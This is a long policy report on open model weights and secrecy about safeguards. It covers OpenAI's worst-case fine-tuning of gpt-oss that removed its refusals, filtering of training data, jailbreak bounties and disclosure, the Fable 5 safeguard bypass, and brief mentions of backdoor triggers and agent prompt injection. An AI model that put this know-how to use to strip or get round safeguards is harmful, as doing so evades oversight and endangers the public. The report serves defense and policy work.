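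Open weights also help researchers. Some research on how models work requires looking at the numbers inside them, which a company's ordinary service doesn't show. With open weights, researchers can also check a developer's claims and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. A company that keeps its weights closed can give outsiders similar access, but it then chooses who examines its product.

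Users can also fix some faults in open-weight models. If a model writes poorly in a minority language, speakers of that language can fine-tune the model without waiting for a company that sees no profit in the work.

Advocates of openness add that closed models leak anyway, so secrecy can keep a model from honest researchers without keeping it from rivals. A spy may steal the weights, or a competitor may distill the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But theft by one government is much less dangerous than publication, because that government has good reason not to share the weights. Distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, and the owner can try to detect it.

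The last argument for open weights is that they spread power. If only a few companies have capable models, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms. Open weights don't remove the advantage of wealth, though, because someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 still needs eight expensive chips to run it. Its developer also still decides whether there will be another version.

### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

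Public scrutiny makes software safer when someone finds a flaw, a programmer fixes it and users install the patch. Each of these steps is harder with a model.

Testers can discover that a model misbehaves, but they can't read its billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Resilient Cyber warns that someone could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger. Andres Freund traced a half-second delay to the XZ backdoor because he could examine the library's code. A researcher with a similar suspicion about a model might never find the cause, even with access to the weights.

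The fault may also have no local fix. A programmer could repair Heartbleed by adding a check on the length of a message, but a model's developer usually has to train the model further and hope that the bad behaviour disappears without side effects. Such training often hides an ability instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A company can also break a model's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless documents.

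Even a perfect fix to an open model may not reach the copies people have already downloaded. Users of OpenSSL wanted the Heartbleed patch because the flaw put them in danger. Similarly, a company will want a new version of a model if a web page can trick its AI assistant into revealing private data. A criminal who uses a model to write malware, however, has no reason to replace it with one that refuses. Openness can therefore help people fix flaws that harm a model's users, but it helps much less with flaws that let users harm others.

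### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its staff tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They worked on three things:

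- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It soon refused almost none, and its general abilities did not suffer.
- **Biology.** They gave it a web browser and trained it on specialised questions, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes.
- **Hacking.** They trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a program to find a secret string.

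They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1. The hacking training barely helped. The model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

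According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level even after harmful training. OpenAI wanted to release the model and also designed and judged the test, so outsiders should be somewhat cautious about the conclusion. However, Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because they did not give rival open models the same harmful training.

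OpenAI's method is still useful, but its 2025 results on hacking are mostly out of date. The model often failed because it managed its time badly, gave up too early or misused its tools, and newer open models are much better at long tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A developer who wants to publish a model today would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment to measure the current risk. Training can probably still remove a model's refusals about as easily as it did in 2025.

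### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If fine-tuning can remove a refusal, a developer might do better to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). All the models saw 550 billion tokens of text. For some of them, the researchers first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon:

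1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. In one version of the filter, the program discarded all the other documents. In another, a small AI model reread some of them and rescued the harmless ones.

In one study, researchers filtered material on dangerous biology out of the data used to train models. The filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training. The models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They still knew little about it after the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards in a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

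O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened circuit breaking but not filtering. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the attacker gave the model a scientific abstract containing the answer.

| Defense | Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Abstract with the answer | Both attacks together |
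|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Both defenses | Resists | Resists | Fails |

The failures with an abstract are less alarming than they look, because an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it. But an AI that explains the paper and plans the next experiment could still help a beginner a lot.

A bigger limitation is that the attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two chips. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, which would buy more than 7,000 times as much computing if a chip costs $4 an hour to rent. The models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

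Filtering had less encouraging results at OpenAI. The company removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of biology in several datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut. Halving the text on a subject may still leave plenty for a large model to learn from.

Filtering training data is also a poor way to keep a model from helping hackers, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. A model trained without any text about memory errors would be bad at preventing them.

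Even so, a filtered model comes closer than other open models to what Kerckhoffs wanted, a system that can fall into enemy hands without harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses O'Brien and colleagues' work as its example of a tamper-resistant safeguard. Tse and colleagues describe newer research that confines selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. So far researchers have shown this only in small models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into open models promising but early-stage.

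### How far behind open models are

Closing a model gives its owner, and everyone the owner trusts, a head start over people who can use only open models. Researchers estimate this head start by measuring how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates it in days for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's estimates for both general ability and hacking. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

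| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
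| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Open models do better on public questions, perhaps because their developers have trained them on similar ones, so the shortest estimates of their lag may be too low. A lag of about half a year seems a reasonable estimate for hacking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. The October figure does not suggest it has kept narrowing.

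These estimates weaken the case for restricting only American open models. Kimi and GLM are Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi by almost three months. If Amazon had never published Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded a better model. But an American company that published its strongest closed model would give attackers several months of progress at once. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but that doesn't justify publishing a more dangerous model.

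### What attackers use

The feared wave of AI attacks did not arrive for much of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September.

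The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so both open and closed models seem to be contributing. The agency did not say how much of the rise came from each. A company with a closed model can shut down resellers' accounts when it finds them, which gives it some chance of reducing its model's contribution.

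None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC thought standard security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So far, attackers have mostly used AI to find forgotten passwords and unpatched machines faster, but that may change. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet sent them to users. Anyone can now download a model that does this and run it without supervision.

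Some security specialists conclude that restricting the strongest models achieves little. Resilient Cyber cites tests by the security company AISLE, in which all eight small open models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had already found. But recognising a flaw that someone else has located is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

### Project Glasswing as a release policy

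Project Glasswing was an attempt to use a closed model's head start for defense. Only its members could use Mythos Preview, but their customers benefited too, because they received the patches. This arrangement is close to Swire's military paradigm, in which defenders share a secret only with their friends.

According to Mosk's figures, the programme worked well for its members, who found and fixed many more flaws without seeing more of them exploited. A public release in April would have let Cal.com and every volunteer maintainer search their own code, but attackers would have had the same model on the same day. Because repairs were already far behind discoveries, delaying the release probably helped defenders more than wider access would have.

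Companies outside the programme faced the same future attackers without the same tool, and Anthropic, a private company with its own competitors and customers, decided who would get it. Outside researchers made up for some of this when they moved on to other companies' products. Anthropic's later safeguards caused a milder version of the problem. When it restored access to Fable 5 in July, it passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, and it admitted that the new filter flagged harmless coding work more often. Security researchers complained that this interrupted legitimate work.

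The head start was always going to be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that in October GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI warned in July that open models might take longer to match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Even so, Glasswing's members should probably have planned on a head start of months rather than years.

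Z.ai tried something similar before publishing GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that the company, citing the risk of misuse, first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. A developer who intends to publish weights can therefore still give defenders some time, but the delay helps only if they use it to fix flaws. GLM-5.3 could still write the attacks on Firefox afterwards.

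### From marginal risk to current policy

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to watch for evidence that it should. Debate at the time centred on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. The idea was a useful correction to studies that counted everything harmful a model could say, including facts available in any library.

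If developers may release a model's weights whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last open model, the total risk can grow without any single release looking reckless. Ten releases in a row, each 7% more capable than the last, would almost double the capability available to attackers. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

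The comparison can also mislead when the existing model is closed. Even if an open model is no better at hacking than a closed one that criminals can already pay to use, releasing it adds risk, because its developer, unlike the closed model's owner, cannot ban them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They would also require the heaviest testing for an open model that outperforms the best closed models, and only light checks for one well below them.

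The United States has no ban on open weights. Mozilla, which favours openness, reports that the government debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The government's strongest action that summer was to cut off foreign access to models from Anthropic, a closed developer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to require safety evaluations before anyone releases a frontier model, open or closed. Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed open models down, because they compete with its products.

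European rules already apply to the most capable open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against attack, even if they publish the weights. Someone who substantially changes such a model can become subject to a developer's duties. In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open source communities to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and list prohibited uses. A list of prohibited uses won't deter criminals, and people who upload modified versions often drop such conditions. It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone changes a published model and uses it to cause harm.

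## Secrecy about a model's safeguards

A company that keeps its weights closed must still decide how much to say about its safeguards. It could explain how its filters work, publish their test results and disclose which attacks got past them, or keep all of this secret. Attackers can strip the safeguards out of a model with open weights. They can't do this to a closed model, so they look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests.

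### What carries over from computer security

Security engineers have argued for decades about how much to reveal, and Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from their experience. Good engineers write down both the threats a system stops and those it does not. Hall and colleagues see less of this in AI research, and they want descriptions precise enough that anyone who thinks of a new attack can check whether the designers meant to stop it. Anthropic, for example, concedes in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protection against weapons misuse is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help from the model.

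Software companies often used to answer reports of flaws with legal threats. Many now invite reports, fix the flaw and let the researcher publish afterwards. Hall and colleagues see the earlier hostility repeated in AI companies, whose terms of service often discourage the testing that would find flaws. They also argue that openness helps people who never read a technical document, because most users of encryption or AI can't judge it themselves and depend on experts who can examine it.

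They concede that AI differs from other software in several ways:

- A model's behavior depends on its training data, so a full explanation may expose private text.
- It can be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model repeats text it has memorised, the researcher might owe a warning to the developer, the text's owner or the people it describes.
- Developers have to trade privacy against performance, and a change can have unexpected side effects.
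- Many AI systems optimise for a measure, and people who know the measure can game it.

The last difference matters most for safeguards. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful when people know how it works. A filter that blocks requests above a certain score partly fits that description. Hall and colleagues also base their case for openness on the history of computer security, and they do not measure whether openly described safeguards withstand attacks better.

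### Why companies withhold detail

Anthropic gives three reasons for publishing only a redacted version of its safeguards report. The full version contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analyses it had not finished. Only the second concerns security. A company could label each omission with its reason, so that readers could tell omissions that protect the public from those that protect its business. Anthropic published as much as it did in the hope that other developers could use the detail to build similar protections.

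Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They suspect, without direct evidence, that companies also fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. That fear would explain why some reports go unanswered.

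### Testing against informed attackers

A company should test its safeguards against people who know how they work, even if it intends to keep the design secret. If uninformed testers fail to break the safeguards, the company can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the testers just hadn't worked them out. Real attackers may have more time, or help from a former employee. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defenses often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Two of these defenses had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through more than 95% once attackers adapted.

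Secrecy may still slow attackers down. Suppose an informed attacker needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and secrecy makes the search take five times as long. The first attacker then needs 250 hours, but if they post the jailbreak online, the next one needs only a few minutes. The company therefore gains most from secrecy if it detects and fixes the jailbreak before it spreads.

Fixing a filter is much easier than recovering stolen weights, because the filter runs on the company's own servers. Anthropic says it can often adjust its filters within 1 to 10 days, though a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. It also runs slower checks for jailbreaks the filters missed. These resemble Swire's hidden camera, since an attacker whose request succeeds may not know that anyone has noticed, so there is a good case for keeping their details secret. One drawback for customers is that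 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of their data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

### What bounties have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of a public test. It invited people to get past an early version of its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four obtained answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none spent less than 33.

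The answers they got were also less complete. Jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for answers from a model without safeguards. However, testers usually moved on once an answer had passed, so a patient attacker might have done better. The filters Anthropic later released were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to get past than the ones in the test.

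Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company calculated that this is $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, but most people who try will earn nothing. If 339 people each spent 50 hours and four won the full amount, the average pay would be about $6 an hour. Many would give up sooner, so the real average would be higher, but the best testers can probably earn more elsewhere. OpenAI doubled its own reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

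The programmes differ a great deal in what they let people say afterwards:

| Programme | Who can take part | Highest reward | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Accepted applicants | $26,000 (May 2025) | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 (July 2026) | Nothing, under a confidentiality agreement |
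| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the agreement. A temporary ban on publishing protects the public while the company repairs the flaw, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a permanent ban mostly protects the company's reputation. A permanent ban also makes the work less attractive to researchers who want credit for their discoveries. In Park and Park's game, this lowers the reward for honest searchers without changing the reward for criminals.

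Researchers who won't sign have few other options. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, and says companies listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are. Both would like developers to rely more on outside testers, which could bias their account of the published terms, but readers can easily check that account against the terms themselves.

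Companies are more willing to hear about flaws that hurt their own customers. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. It excluded jailbreaks, which it handles through its private programmes.

### Government testers and the Fable 5 dispute

A government institute can test safeguards as an informed attacker would, without telling the public how they work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading models by late 2025. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had until then shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. When the UK government announced that first public report in December 2025, it said that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get past every system's safeguards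 in some way.

That is useful to know and gives attackers almost no help. But the public has to trust the institute's summary. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon researchers testing the model got past its safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, though it had an obvious interest in reporting this.

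Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
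- how easily attackers can find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets no points for the last item, while one that is already public gets the maximum. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating. Evaluators can also raise the rating if there is no quick fix. If other available tools can already do what the jailbreak makes possible, the rating is zero, so a jailbreak can become less serious as those tools improve.

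### Protecting researchers who report flaws

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had kept the promise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that researchers hesitated because, under many companies' terms, they could lose their accounts without any right of appeal, or be sued, for testing a model for harmful answers. The paper proposes that companies protect people who test in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

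The US Justice Department had already said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not clearly cover testing whether a model gives dangerous advice, and it does not stop a company from closing the tester's account. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published standard terms that AI companies can adopt to authorise such testing. The terms help only if companies adopt them, and someone still has to decide who is acting in good faith.

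Researchers with legal protection still need to know where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Their tool, also called FLARE-AI, requires six answers and produces a standard report that the user can send to several organisations at once. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say the tool came out of two years of work, which began with arguing for legal protection and for extending coordinated disclosure from security flaws to safety flaws. When the tool launched in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

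### When several companies' models share a flaw

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. The person who finds it may not check whether it does, and the company that receives the report has little reason to warn its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports. A confidentiality agreement can make matters worse if it leaves unclear whether the researcher may tell other companies. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 expressly allows researchers to do so.

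The software industry solved part of this problem with coordinators such as CERT/CC, which tells all affected vendors about a flaw and agrees with them on a date to publish it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC can now receive reports from FLARE-AI and check whether other products have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks, which would also grade them, pay the people who find them and publish statistics.

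Telling more companies increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the details before publication, the chance that at least one of ten recipients leaks them is about 18%. The coordinator can reduce this risk by first sending each company only the details it needs to test its own model.

An agreed publication date works well when everyone will have a patch by then. But one company may need a week to fix a jailbreak and another several months, and nobody can update the open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI should therefore learn from biosecurity, where flaws are also hard to fix, as well as from computer security. A researcher could still publish on the agreed date that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how each company responded, but hold back the method until the main developers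 have dealt with it. This would put pressure on a company that ignores the report, without helping attackers.

Some evidence is dangerous or illegal to share. If a model produces images of child sexual abuse, for example, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping a copy as proof. FLARE-AI asks about such evidence at the start and sends the person to the proper authorities.

### What to publish

Companies can reveal a lot about their safeguards without giving attackers much help.

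| Information | Use to the public | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| General design, and what the filters should block | Experts can look for gaps | Small, since attackers can learn much of it by sending requests |
| Test results and failure rates | Customers and governments can compare companies | Small, though they may learn which model is weakest |
| Number of jailbreaks reported and time taken to fix them | Shows whether the company responds | Small |
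| Exact thresholds for blocking | Small | Large, because they show how far a request can go |
| Working jailbreaks | Proof that a flaw exists | Large, until every affected company has a fix |

Companies can show the last two privately to government testers, auditors and other affected developers. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's filters comes close to this division. It lists the kinds of hacking request that the filters should block or allow, and says that they are set to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. It does not give the scores at which the filters block a request.

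A failure rate means little unless the company also says how it ran the test. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would cut that chance to about 5%, but an attacker who opened 20 accounts could bring it back to 63%. Readers need to know how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards and whether the company could ban them. The company can publish all of this and keep the test questions private, so that neither attackers nor its own engineers can prepare for them.
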